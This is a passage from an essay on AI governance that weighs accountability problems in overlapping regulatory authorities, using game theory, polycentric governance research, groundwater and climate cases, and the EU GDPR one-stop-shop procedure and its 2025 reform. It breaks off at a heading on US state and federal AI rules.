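A Portuguese authority that asks the AI Office to investigate a developer's chatbot knows where to send the request and when to expect an answer. Most of the bodies that can set norms for the chatbot, such as consumer regulators, standards organisations, school boards and the developer, have no such arrangement with one another. Often no rule determines which of them has to act when something goes wrong.

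Much of the fragmentation objection to arrangements like this concerns accountability. Accountability here means that the people a decision affects can find out who made it, get an explanation, and impose a consequence.

Critics often treat four problems as one. Responsibility can be split among so many bodies that none answers for the result, bodies can wait for each other to act, companies and governments can choose the authority that favors them most, and authorities can make demands that can't all be met. Separating these problems helps because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, giving a second regulator the power to step in makes a lazy regulator less likely to go unnoticed, but it also makes a company more likely to receive incompatible orders.

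### Responsibility spread too thin

Suppose the fifteen-year-old's homework app gives her a dangerous answer. The developer had trained the model to recognise distress, but not in the slang she used. The company that made the app had cut the safety instructions to save money. The school had switched off alerts after a run of false alarms, and a regulator had accepted the company's safety plan without testing it. The answer reached her only because all four failed, so each can truthfully say that its mistake alone would have done no harm. Her parents can complain to all four, and each can refer them to the other three. Since each expects to escape most of the blame, each has less reason to be careful next time.

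Courts can hold several parties liable for one injury, which limits the problem, but it is expensive to find out who was responsible through a lawsuit.

HIV policy in South Africa provides some of the most direct evidence. In *The perils of polycentric governance of infectious disease in South Africa* (2011), the political scientist Evan Lieberman studied the Eastern Cape, a province where several levels of government, foreign donors and charities all worked on the disease in the same places. Lieberman conducted structured interviews with clinic administrators, party leaders, traditional healers and others in four municipalities, surveyed local councillors, and commissioned a question about responsibility for HIV in a 2009 national survey of adults.

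Lieberman reported in *How should infectious disease be governed to promote efficacy and accountability?* that South Africans overwhelmingly thought the disease was primarily the national government's responsibility, although the provinces led on health. Fewer than a fifth of Eastern Cape residents named foreign donors or civil society as appropriate authorities, though both played very large roles. Voters who blame the wrong government for a badly run clinic can't do much to improve it by voting.

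The interviews showed duplication as well as gaps. In some areas the municipality and the province each ran clinics, and they fought over funding because the provincial clinics generally had more. Municipalities struggled to hire long-term staff because they depended on money from higher levels of government. Charities complained about the time they lost on paperwork for donors such as PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme. These charities were accountable, perhaps too much so, to funders abroad rather than to patients.

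This was an exploratory study of one province, with no centrally run province for comparison, and Lieberman says it doesn't identify the best structure. The survey result is also ambiguous, because some respondents may have known that the province was in charge but thought it shouldn't be. A single clear authority would not have guaranteed better care either, since South Africa's national government had obstructed antiretroviral treatment in the early 2000s. The study is good evidence that many overlapping bodies can leave citizens unable to direct their complaints, but weak evidence that fewer bodies would have saved more lives.

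Lieberman scorns the usual remedy of telling everyone to coordinate. He compares rival organisations given this advice to children in a candy store whose parents tell them to choose the healthiest snacks. They might do it, but probably not without incentives and enforceable sanctions. Setting up a coordinating body doesn't necessarily help either. *Implementing a multi-sectoral response to HIV*, a study of AIDS councils in Mpumalanga, another South African province, found that the activities in the provincial plan had no funding and that some council members paid their own fares to reach distant wards.

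Lawmakers can at least make roles clearer. *Governance, coordination, and accountability in public health emergency preparedness and response*, a research review, notes that analyses of Hurricane Katrina found both ambiguous roles and breakdowns in coordination. It also notes that studies of Guinea described legal reforms after Ebola as strengthening accountability. Both findings are associations, and a disaster on Katrina's scale might have overwhelmed agencies even if their roles had been clear.

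Responsibility can also be split within one company. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, describes an AI lending system for which technology staff run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the regulations, lawyers manage liability, a data team oversees the datasets and operational managers act on the results. Frimpong suggests that regulation can multiply such groups while weakening the company's control over the system. The paper doesn't test this, and regulation could instead require the company to name one person who answers for the system. Still, the paper gives a reason not to assume that an AI system is better controlled because more people oversee it.

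### Waiting for someone else to act

Suppose that five regulators learn that a chatbot has encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves, and all five want someone to act. One investigation would be enough, because the company would then change the product for everybody. But whichever regulator investigates has to pay for the staff and face the company's lawyers, so each would rather another did it. If they all wait, the chatbot stays as it is.

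Whether adding regulators makes inaction less likely depends on how each one responds to the others. If each acts with probability 0.5 regardless of what the rest do, the chance that none acts falls from 0.25 with two regulators to about 0.03 with five.

The result reverses if each regulator takes the others into account. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Let *b* be what each regulator gains if at least one of them acts, and let *c* be what a regulator loses by acting, where *c* is smaller than *b*. The *n* regulators decide at the same time, and each waits with probability *q*.

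1. A regulator that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain.
2. A regulator that waits gets *b* unless all the others wait too. The chance of that is *q*^(*n* − 1), so waiting is worth *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)) on average.
3. If one option were worth more, every regulator would choose it. So in an equilibrium where they all sometimes act and sometimes wait, the two options must be worth the same, which means that *q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*.
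4. The chance that all *n* wait is *q*^*n*, which works out as (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

Suppose an investigation is worth 100 to each regulator and costs 25, so that *c*/*b* is 0.25.

| Regulators | Chance none acts, if each acts independently with probability 0.5 | Chance none acts, in the volunteer's dilemma | Chance that any given regulator acts, in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
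| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

In the dilemma, a sole regulator always acts, because no one else can and the benefit of acting outweighs the burden. With two regulators, there is a 6 per cent chance that nobody acts. A third doubles that chance, and adding more raises it further towards 25 per cent.

People who think several regulators are safer than one usually assume that the regulators' failures are independent. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that a decentralised set of institutions would fail as badly as a broken central one only if all of its members failed at once. But if every regulator relied on the same report from the developer, and the report left out the crucial facts one time in five, the chance that none would act could not fall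 below 20 per cent, however many regulators there were.

The volunteer's dilemma may overstate the risk that no regulator will act, though, because regulators can talk to each other. The game also has equilibria in which one particular regulator acts, as everyone expects, and the rest wait. A rule that names a lead authority could produce this result without abolishing the others. The theory also predicts that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer. When the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith (2017) tested this in the laboratory, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer. How often a fifth regulator makes inaction more likely is therefore unclear. This seems most likely to happen when the regulators can't see what the others are doing and investigations are expensive.

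### Choosing the friendliest forum

A developer that faces several authorities may be able to choose the most lenient, move there or apply there for approval, and then operate everywhere else by relying on that one authority's decision. Stricter authorities lose the company's investment, and some relax their rules to win it back. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that AI companies are apt to seek out more permissive jurisdictions wherever borders constrain the technology at all.

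This works only if approval in one place gives a company access to the others, and for a consumer chatbot it often doesn't. Connecticut's rules on self-harm, for example, apply to any operator with users there. An operator that doesn't want to maintain several versions of its product might then follow the strictest rule everywhere, the reverse of what the objection predicts. The objection is more convincing about where a company trains its models, because the users don't have to live there.

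Governments choose forums too. In the dispute over intellectual property that Cihon and colleagues describe, developed countries resisted letting the UN's trade and development conference handle the subject. They pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. Cihon and colleagues add that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

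The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states often prefer fragmented international law and help keep it fragmented. These states make many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones, negotiate them at one-off or infrequent meetings, and avoid creating courts or secretariats with much independence. When weaker states gain influence in one forum, powerful states move to another. Weaker states lose bargaining power because they can't easily trade support on one issue for concessions on another, and because it is hard to build a coalition in every forum. Benvenisti and Downs add that powerful states escape responsibility for the resulting disorder because it looks accidental.

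That last step makes their argument about accountability as well as power, because nobody has to defend a system that nobody seems to have designed. But they infer what states intended from results that suited those states, and fragmentation can also arise because states disagree. Powerful states also don't need fragmentation to get their way. Cihon and colleagues note that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO are all centralised, had American support, and may just have given state power an institutional form.

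Weaker parties can also switch forums. Campaigners who had given up on the existing landmine talks took the issue elsewhere and got the Ottawa Treaty, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. But parties with more money can keep doing this for longer. A single institution is easier for lobbyists to target, but a system of many institutions favours whoever can send representatives to all of them. A developer with offices in thirty countries can probably do that, unlike an association of parents.

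### Demands that conflict

Two authorities can both have valid power over a company and still give it incompatible orders. Suppose one state requires a chatbot to alert parents when a child mentions self-harm, and another forbids it to disclose what a child says in confidence. If a child lives in one state and goes to boarding school in the other, the developer can't obey both laws while serving that child. It can withdraw the product, break whichever law carries the smaller penalty, or spend a long time in court. Whatever it does, it can blame the conflict between the laws, and each legislature can blame the other.

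Rules that differ without conflicting are a lesser problem. If one state requires a developer to provide a crisis line number and another requires it to alert a parent, the developer can do both. Compliance costs more, but everyone still knows who is responsible for what.

Separate regimes in international law have come into conflict. For decades the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. The treaty therefore worked against climate policy until governments amended it. Cihon and colleagues use the case to show what can happen when no institution has the authority to manage an overlap. It also shows that governments can eventually correct a conflict between separate regimes, although in this case they took far too long.

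For AI, there is much better evidence that authorities differ than that they conflict. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They measured which terms tended to appear within fifteen words of each other. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. The Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things, and that their frameworks are mutually unintelligible.

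The first conclusion is plausible, but the second goes beyond the data. A company can put a model through a European conformity assessment, test its robustness for American customers and label its output for Chinese regulators. The word patterns suggest that three governments might each declare a model "safe" and mean different things by it, which would confuse the public, but they don't show that any two of the rules are impossible to obey together. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) does assert that companies running AI systems across these jurisdictions face irreconcilable conflicts, and adds that most organisations can't say whether governing a system in one country creates liability in another.

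Regulators also face conflicting demands. Black (2008), in *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes*, examines what happens when several audiences call the same body to account. An AI standards body, for instance, might need engineers to respect its work, companies to adopt it and the public to trust it. Long private meetings with engineers from the largest developers could please the engineers and companies but alienate the public.

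Black also describes accountability relationships as dialectical, meaning roughly that influence runs both ways. A body that has to explain itself will try to shape who judges it and by what standard. Black analyzes these relationships but doesn't measure how often they fail, and argues that reformers should understand them before proposing more ways to improve accountability. If Black is right, adding another overseer adds accountability but also changes whom the body tries to satisfy, as the South African charities found when their donors wanted reports.

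### Whether to put one body in charge

Most of these problems seem to call for a single authority, and Cihon and colleagues assessed early on whether AI should have one internationally. They define fragmentation as a patchwork of international organisations that work on the same issue but differ in scope, membership and often rules. A system fragmented in this sense might still coordinate itself quite well, and they leave open whether a fragmented system for AI would.

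Their case for a central body rests mainly on power and cost. When many forums meet at the same time in different countries, campaign groups and poorer states can't attend them all, and each forum has to recruit its own machine learning experts, who are scarce. A strong central body can also influence other institutions. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures because they feared conflict with the WTO's rules. Such avoidance makes policy more coherent but does some harm to the environment.

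One argument against a central body is that agreement among many countries is slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. A central body also has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. On AI, the countries with the most advanced systems are among those least likely to accept strict rules.

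Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse and would be hard to replace. They recommended watching whether the existing institutions organised themselves. This position was sensible in 2020 and is still hard to dispute, because so much depends on what counts as "well-designed". Their historical cases mostly concern governments making rules for governments, whereas developers set many of the norms for AI.

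Chesterman presses this point in a review of a later book by Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the paper. The book uses the word "we" more than 400 times, often to say what "we" should do about AI. But a few companies decide what to build, what safeguards to include and when to release it, while states control markets and infrastructure, and the companies and states have no common plan. A proposal addressed to "we" has the same weakness as a system in which everyone is partly responsible, because if nothing happens, no particular government or company has failed.

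### What a map of institutions can show

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue without a hierarchy among them. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Johannes Geith set out to track international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 by their scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. In 2025, Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg published a mapping of more than a hundred institutions. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarise the mapping as showing a field with no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only weak differentiation by function.

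These findings describe conditions in which the problems above could arise, but they don't show that the problems have occurred. Without a hierarchy, no institution can settle a conflict between two others. If many institutions do similar work, they may duplicate it or wait for each other. The concentration in Europe is a reason to ask who has a voice. So is a 2024 UN estimate, cited by Chesterman, that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred countries belonged to none. But a hundred institutions with similar functions could also be checking each other's work.

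Guey and colleagues compared the design of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, with 14 other instruments and institutions. They scored each one's membership from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every country. To score its priorities, they added up its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted its emphasis on rights and safety. They also gave it up to five points for formal structure, depending on whether it had a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a clear membership. Four of the results show the range of scores.

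| Institution or instrument | Openness of membership (0 to 1) | Priorities (positive means sovereignty and development) | Formal structure (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

They found that no existing organisation combined universal membership with a focus on development and no test of shared values. The index of priorities is lopsided because it adds three items and subtracts two. An institution that gave full weight to all five would score +1 and look as if it favoured sovereignty and development. The researchers also did not formally check whether different people would assign the same scores. Still, the gap between the proposed organisation and the AI Act is too large for either problem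 to explain.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guey and colleagues had predicted that its members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, that it would impose no political condition on joining, and that its membership would overlap little with that of the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders tied it to shared democratic values. The members named in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon, which broadly fits the first prediction. They also include Brazil, which belongs to the Global Partnership too, so there is some overlap.

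The organisation lies outside the UN system, though the UN Secretary-General attended the signing and Xinhua describes it as committed to the purposes of the UN Charter. A government that dislikes how talks are going at the UN could now take its proposals to Shanghai, or the other way round. The map can't show whether governments will do this. Guey and colleagues thought that, given its design, the organisation could become a competitor to Western bodies, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries agree a common position before negotiating elsewhere. They considered the last most likely and called it "a caucus with an address". A caucus could make the wider system more accountable by giving weak states a stronger voice, but a competitor could make it easier for strong states to avoid rules they don't want.

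Other observers see less to worry about. Bennett School's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes regional forums, representing 62 per cent of the world's economy, that take a practical approach to shared safety aims and adapt it to local needs. Participants in a discussion summarised in Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* broadly agreed that the number of instruments was not itself the problem. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues' *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already separated the empirical study of AI governance from the normative question of how good it is. Assessing accountability requires both, since someone has to decide who is owed an answer before anyone can measure how often those people get one.

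The existing scores don't measure this. An institution can earn all five of Guey and colleagues' points for formal structure without having a complaints procedure, an independent court or any duty to explain its decisions. The AI Act earns all five, but its score doesn't show whether the teenager's parents could find out that one regulator supervises the developer's chatbot and another supervises the homework app. A map of international institutions also largely leaves out the developer, whose training choices may affect the teenager more than any of those institutions do.

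Cihon and colleagues proposed more useful measurements of how far institutions' rules contradict each other, what steps the institutions take to work together, and whether they move to fill gaps. They suggested surveys of experts, network analysis and software that looks for contradictions between documents. Even these would mostly record what institutions publish and what experts think of them. For a more direct test, researchers could follow a sample of harms, ask every body with some authority over each case whether it was responsible, and record which of them acted, how long it took and whether the people affected got an explanation. They could repeat this in places with more and fewer overlapping authorities. Lieberman's question to South Africans about who was responsible for HIV is closer to such a test than any of the maps of AI governance.

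## The defence of overlapping authorities and the rules they need

Defenders of polycentric governance would welcome a test like that, as long as it included real central authorities. They accuse critics of comparing messy real overlap with an imagined central authority that has enough staff, knows what is happening everywhere and favours nobody. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz called this sort of comparison the "nirvana approach". Real central authorities also miss harms and give in to lobbyists, and their mistakes usually affect everyone.

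Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues spent much of the 1970s comparing large and small American police departments that served similar neighbourhoods. Reformers wanted to merge the small departments into large ones, which they expected to be more professional and efficient. The researchers found no case in which a large department did better across several measures, as Ostrom recounts in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*. Scale did help with some support work, such as running a crime laboratory.

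Defenders sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. Ostrom Workshop's *A PG by Any Other Name* presents polycentric governance as an "ideal type" that combines the advantages of several incomplete arrangements. Any real government would look bad compared with that ideal. UC Davis' *Polycentric Governance* criticises researchers for no longer comparing polycentric arrangements with centralised ones.

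### What overlap can provide

Overlap can provide a backup when one body fails. If the regulator in charge of the homework app ignores the parents' complaint, a consumer agency or a court may still act. A backup requires at least two bodies with power over the same case.

Experiments, by contrast, require each body to be able to try its own rule without the others overriding it. Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* treats policies as experiments because nobody can fully predict how a new rule will work in a complicated setting. If schools try different alert rules, they can find out which ones stop pupils from confiding in the chatbot.

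Dividing authority also protects against a mistake by a single central authority, though this protection is easy to overstate. Suppose ten towns each need a rule for school chatbots, and any new rule has a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly. The towns can share one rule, or each can write its own, in which case the ten rules succeed or fail independently.

| | One shared rule | Ten separate rules |
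|---|---|---|
| Average number of towns with a bad rule | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all ten have a bad rule | 20% | About 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that no town has a bad rule | 80% | 11% |

Separate rules replace an occasional failure everywhere at once with a near-certain failure somewhere, without reducing the average number of failures. This is a good trade if the failing towns notice and copy the others, but a bad one if a single failure can hurt everybody. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful if all ten schools use the same model.

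Ostrom defended polycentric systems because they contain both small and large bodies, and each can help when the other fails. She thought many separate local bodies would not be enough. Some communities never organise, local elites take over others, and a small group may lack scientific advice or face a problem that crosses its borders.

### The conditions for success

In 2019 Keith Carlisle and Rebecca Gruby published a model of when polycentric systems deliver these benefits. They listed conditions that make such a system likely to work well:

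- General rules and norms apply across the whole system.
- The bodies use different kinds of institution, work at several levels, and have jurisdictions that match the boundaries of the problem.
- Bodies at different levels have regular ways to exchange information, deliberate and learn.
- Bodies have to answer for what they do, to one another as well as to the public.
- They have several ways to resolve conflicts, both formal and informal.

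McGinnis adds that coordination among many bodies takes time and money, so overlap is worth having only where the gains from acting together outweigh them. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023), which McGinnis co-wrote, takes up this condition.

Baldwin and colleagues collected 179 empirical articles and looked closely at 112. Nearly a dozen studies found that polycentric arrangements gave people opportunities to experiment and learn, but at least five reported that this didn't happen automatically. Several found that systems coped well with shocks if the governing bodies shared information and coordinated. But at least a dozen studies found that coordination took more resources, at least eight reported weak accountability, and at least seven described the exclusion of marginalised groups. Some, mostly in poorer countries, found that new participatory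 bodies had pushed aside the local authorities they were supposed to strengthen.

We can't infer from these counts how often overlap works, because researchers chose cases that interested them and most studies covered two years or less. The longer studies are more informative. One compared lobster fisheries in Maine and Nova Scotia over time. Fishers in Maine could change the rules in response to results, while those in Nova Scotia had less opportunity to do so, and the governance system there declined.

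Baldwin and colleagues conclude that studies have documented both the benefits and the drawbacks of polycentric governance but have done little to explain why some cases go well and others badly. Carlisle and Gruby's list of conditions is therefore best read as a set of plausible hypotheses. Defenders can also use the list to explain away almost any failure by pointing to a missing condition, unless researchers check the conditions before they know the result.

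### Groundwater in Los Angeles

The best-known success is the West Basin, a body of groundwater under the coast of Los Angeles County that Ostrom studied for her doctorate. By the 1940s, cities, water companies and factories were pumping out far more than rain replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Each had reason to keep pumping as long as the others did.

In 1945 two water companies and the city of Torrance sued the other pumpers. The court asked a state agency to determine how much water there was and who was using it. Meanwhile the pumpers negotiated cuts through a private association, and most signed an interim agreement in 1955. Local voters created one special district to import water and later a second, which taxed pumping to pay for refilling the basin. A county agency injected fresh water along the coast to hold back the sea. In 1961 the court made the limits binding, including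 on the city of Hawthorne, which had refused to cut its pumping. A state official then reported each party's pumping every year, and the basin is still in use.

No single body managed the whole basin, and the case meets nearly all of Carlisle and Gruby's conditions. But the lawsuit took 16 years to reach a judgment, and the pumpers were able to cut back partly because they could buy water from far away. In the Mojave, a much larger and more varied inland basin, pumpers had the same courts and state laws, but their attempt at a similar settlement collapsed in the 1970s. Good rules helped in the West Basin but were not enough by themselves.

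The West Basin had known boundaries, a meter could measure each pumper's use, and all the pumpers stood to lose their water. AI governance has little that corresponds to this. A developer may lose nothing when its chatbot fails a teenager in another country, and no court has power over everyone involved.

### Climate policy

Climate policy has the same difficulty, since no world court can cap each country's emissions. After governments failed to agree on a strong global treaty in Copenhagen in 2009, many scholars put their hopes in cities, regions, companies and clubs of countries. Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024) describe the propositions that Andrew Jordan and colleagues drew from this literature, including that local action spreads, that bodies adjust to one another and learn from experiments, that trust grows as they do so, and that overarching rules help.

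The results are mixed. Kellner and colleagues report that studies of how governments invent new policies confirm that contact between different levels and kinds of actor is important. Baldwin and colleagues cite one study in which having a variety of institutions helped break a stalemate, but others in which having many bodies able to block a decision slowed it down. They also cite Benjamin Sovacool and Thijs Van de Graaf's study of energy and climate networks, which found that low funding affected performance.

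Separate climate policies can also undercut each other. In 2009 a group of north-eastern American states began charging power stations for their carbon emissions. The economists Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff found that coal plants in those states then generated less electricity, but gas plants in neighbouring areas generated more, which cancelled part of the benefit. A developer that moved its training to a more lenient country would have a similar effect.

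Global emissions have risen since 2009, an apparent failure, but defenders can again point to the record of the alternative. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets centrally, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The climate record is therefore weak evidence that a central authority would have done better. It is stronger evidence that voluntary adjustment has limits when a participant can gain by holding out and, unlike Hawthorne in the West Basin, cannot be bound by a court.

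### Five rules for deciding who prevails

The boarding-school pupil's home state requires chatbots to alert parents, but the school's state forbids it. Lawmakers could resolve this conflict with at least five kinds of rule for deciding which authority prevails, and the choice among them matters.

| Rule | How it works | Result for the pupil | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of powers | A constitution or treaty assigns each subject to one level of government | A national rule, if the list gives children's privacy to the nation | Whether an alert is a matter of privacy, health or education |
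| Minimum floor | Everyone must meet a common minimum, and local bodies may add to it | None, because both states can say they have added protection | Additions that conflict |
| Choice of law | One place's law applies because of its link to the case | An alert if the child's home counts, secrecy if the school's location does | Which link should count |
| Lead regulator | One regulator runs the case on behalf of all | One investigation instead of two | Which state's norm the regulator should apply |
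| Final court | One court's ruling binds everyone | Whatever the court decides | What law the court applies, and whether both states accept it |

A floor, a shared minimum that each state can add to, works well if all the additions go in the same direction, such as a bigger warning label or a faster response. But more disclosure to parents means less privacy for the pupil, so if one state requires more disclosure and another more privacy, they can't both be adding to the same minimum.

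The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) deals with this problem by setting both a minimum and a maximum for access to case files. It gives the parties to certain data protection cases a right to see the file, and allows national law to give them more access. But it bars access to confidential information whatever national law provides, since one party's access can expose another's secrets. The law also includes a choice-of-law rule for charities that complain on someone's behalf. The law of the country where a charity complains determines how it proves its status.

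### The lead regulator in EU data protection

That law reforms the most developed lead-regulator system now in use. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has set common rules on personal data for the EU and three neighbouring countries, but national authorities enforce it. A company operating in many countries would face many investigations of the same conduct if each authority acted separately. The GDPR therefore provides a "one-stop shop". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national authorities sit together, explains it step by step in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

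1. Someone complains to an authority, usually the one at home, or an authority opens a case itself.
2. The authority in the country of the company's main European establishment takes the lead. It investigates and shares information with the other authorities concerned.
3. The lead drafts a decision and sends it to the others.
4. If nobody objects, the lead adopts it. If another authority raises a reasoned objection, the lead can revise the draft.
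5. If they still disagree, the Board makes a binding decision, which the lead has to follow.

In an emergency, any authority can also take measures on its own territory for up to three months. If those are not enough, it can ask the Board to order final measures.

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for transferring users' data to China, after the other authorities agreed to its decision. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the commission also oversaw how large companies based in Ireland train generative AI and opened an inquiry into X's use of European users' data for this purpose.

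If a company has no establishment in Europe, no single authority takes the lead. Italy's regulator could therefore temporarily stop ChatGPT on its own in 2023. The Board set up a taskforce so that authorities could exchange information about such cases, and in 2025 extended its scope from ChatGPT to generative AI.

The system handles many cases. The authorities registered 414 cross-border cases in 2025, up from 350 in 2024, according to Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. They carried out 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, 572 of which were final decisions. The Irish authority concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145 the year before. By the end of 2024 it had concluded 82 per cent of those it had received as lead authority since 2018, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

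The Board made no binding decisions in 2025, and it takes this as a sign of growing consensus. That is plausible, because the authorities had spent years learning what the others would accept. But they might also avoid disputes because disputes are slow and end in court. We can't judge from the number of disputes whether the agreed decisions were good.

Some of the disputes have been about the limits of authority. In 2022 the Board told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's services further, and the Irish authority sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in January 2025. Companies also sue, and a case that Meta brought in 2022 about children's data on Instagram was still undecided according to the Board's report for 2025.

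The lead system also brings back some of the risk that dividing authority was supposed to reduce. Four Irish fines made up nearly half the value of all GDPR fines in 2025. The Irish authority had 295 staff and a budget of about €29 million. If it is slow or mistaken about a large company, people in every other country have to wait or persuade the Board to overrule it.

### The 2025 reform

The main complaint was about delays. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* describes criticism of both delays and differences between national procedures. The new regulation applies from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-Border Processing Complaints* (2025). Most of its changes address weaknesses that critics of overlapping authorities would recognise.

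An authority that receives a valid cross-border complaint has six weeks to resolve it early or pass it to the presumed lead. The presumed lead then has six weeks to accept the case, or to refer it to the Board if authorities disagree about who should lead. If it does neither, the first authority must refer the matter. Authorities must normally share relevant information within a week of getting it. If they can't agree on the scope of a complaint-based investigation, the lead must ask the Board to decide. The complainant can deal with their home authority throughout.

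The lead authority must normally produce a draft decision within 15 months, and can extend this once, by up to 12 months, if a case is exceptionally complex. Another authority can respond to the extension by warning that people need protection. If the lead then misses the extended deadline, the authority that gave the warning can take provisional measures in its own country without proving urgency. This gives the lead a reason to finish and provides the kind of backup that defenders of overlapping authorities describe.

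The deadlines are less strict than they appear, because a late decision remains valid. A court can consider the delay if someone brings a further lawsuit complaining that the authority has not handled the case.

Suppose the teenager in Lisbon wants to complain that a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin used her conversations about self-harm to train a model. She could file the complaint in Portugal, and the Irish authority would investigate. In a complex case, the authority could take more than two years to produce even a draft decision, and she would be 17 by then, but she would at least know whom to ask about her complaint. The investigation would concern only her data, and no lead regulator would decide whether the chatbot should have told her parents.

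### Whether the rules do all the work

The GDPR now has common rules, ways to share information, a body that settles disputes, and courts above that body, so it meets most of the conditions for successful polycentric governance. But the Irish authority leads the teenager's case because the developer has its headquarters in Ireland, and the Board can overrule that authority because the GDPR gives the Board that power. A lawyer could work out both points without using the theory of polycentric governance.

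The objection is that the conflict rules decide every dispute and "polycentric" only names the arrangement that contains them. In the boarding-school case, the five rules variously lead to an alert, secrecy or no answer, and all five can exist in a polycentric system. So anyone who knows only that a system is polycentric can't tell whose norm will prevail. This resembles the superfluity objection to subsidiarity, but it is more damaging to polycentric governance, because subsidiarity at least favours one side when the evidence is unclear.

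Theorists also disagree about how far the definition of polycentric governance should include ways of resolving conflicts and coordinating authorities. The original 1961 description allowed for central mechanisms to resolve conflicts, but on McGinnis's stricter definition, a stronger final court could make a system work better while making it less polycentric. Baldwin and colleagues note that some scholars call a system truly polycentric only if it can produce effective coordination. On that definition, a system whose overlapping authorities end in chaos isn't polycentric, so its failure doesn't count against polycentric governance.

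Defenders can reply that a theory of institutional design does not have to supply verdicts. An economist can explain which auction rules discourage cheating without having a view on who should get the painting. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, similarly use polycentricity to examine how governance works. Confusion arises because, as *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems* observes, the theory mixes claims about how institutions work with claims about how they should work.

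This reply is right about what such a theory can be, and the history of the one-stop shop suggests that the theory could be useful. A designer applying Carlisle and Gruby's conditions would have worried about a lead regulator with no deadline for its draft, no clear duty to share information early and no easy way for others to step in. EU lawmakers fixed these weaknesses only after years of complaints. The theory also gives a reason to prefer some conflict rules to others. If a lead regulator's role partly lapses when it is late, the other authorities can still act, but they cannot if power passes permanently to one office.

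But accepting this reply means giving up the larger claim that polycentric governance can determine whose norms AI should follow. The proposals from Tang and from Leibo and colleagues need to provide an answer when a school, a parent and a developer want different things from the same chatbot. Design theory gives a legislature reasons to set a deadline for a lead regulator and name a backup, but it can't settle whether the lead should be the regulator where the developer is headquartered or the one where the child lives.

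## State or federal rules for AI in the United States

The United States is a fairer test of subsidiarity than most disputes about AI. Its levels of government are nested, so everyone agrees which is more local, and the Supreme Court can settle conflicts between them. Since 2025, federal politicians have been fighting over which state AI laws federal law should displace, or preempt, and what, if anything, should replace them.

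### From the moratorium to the end of 2026

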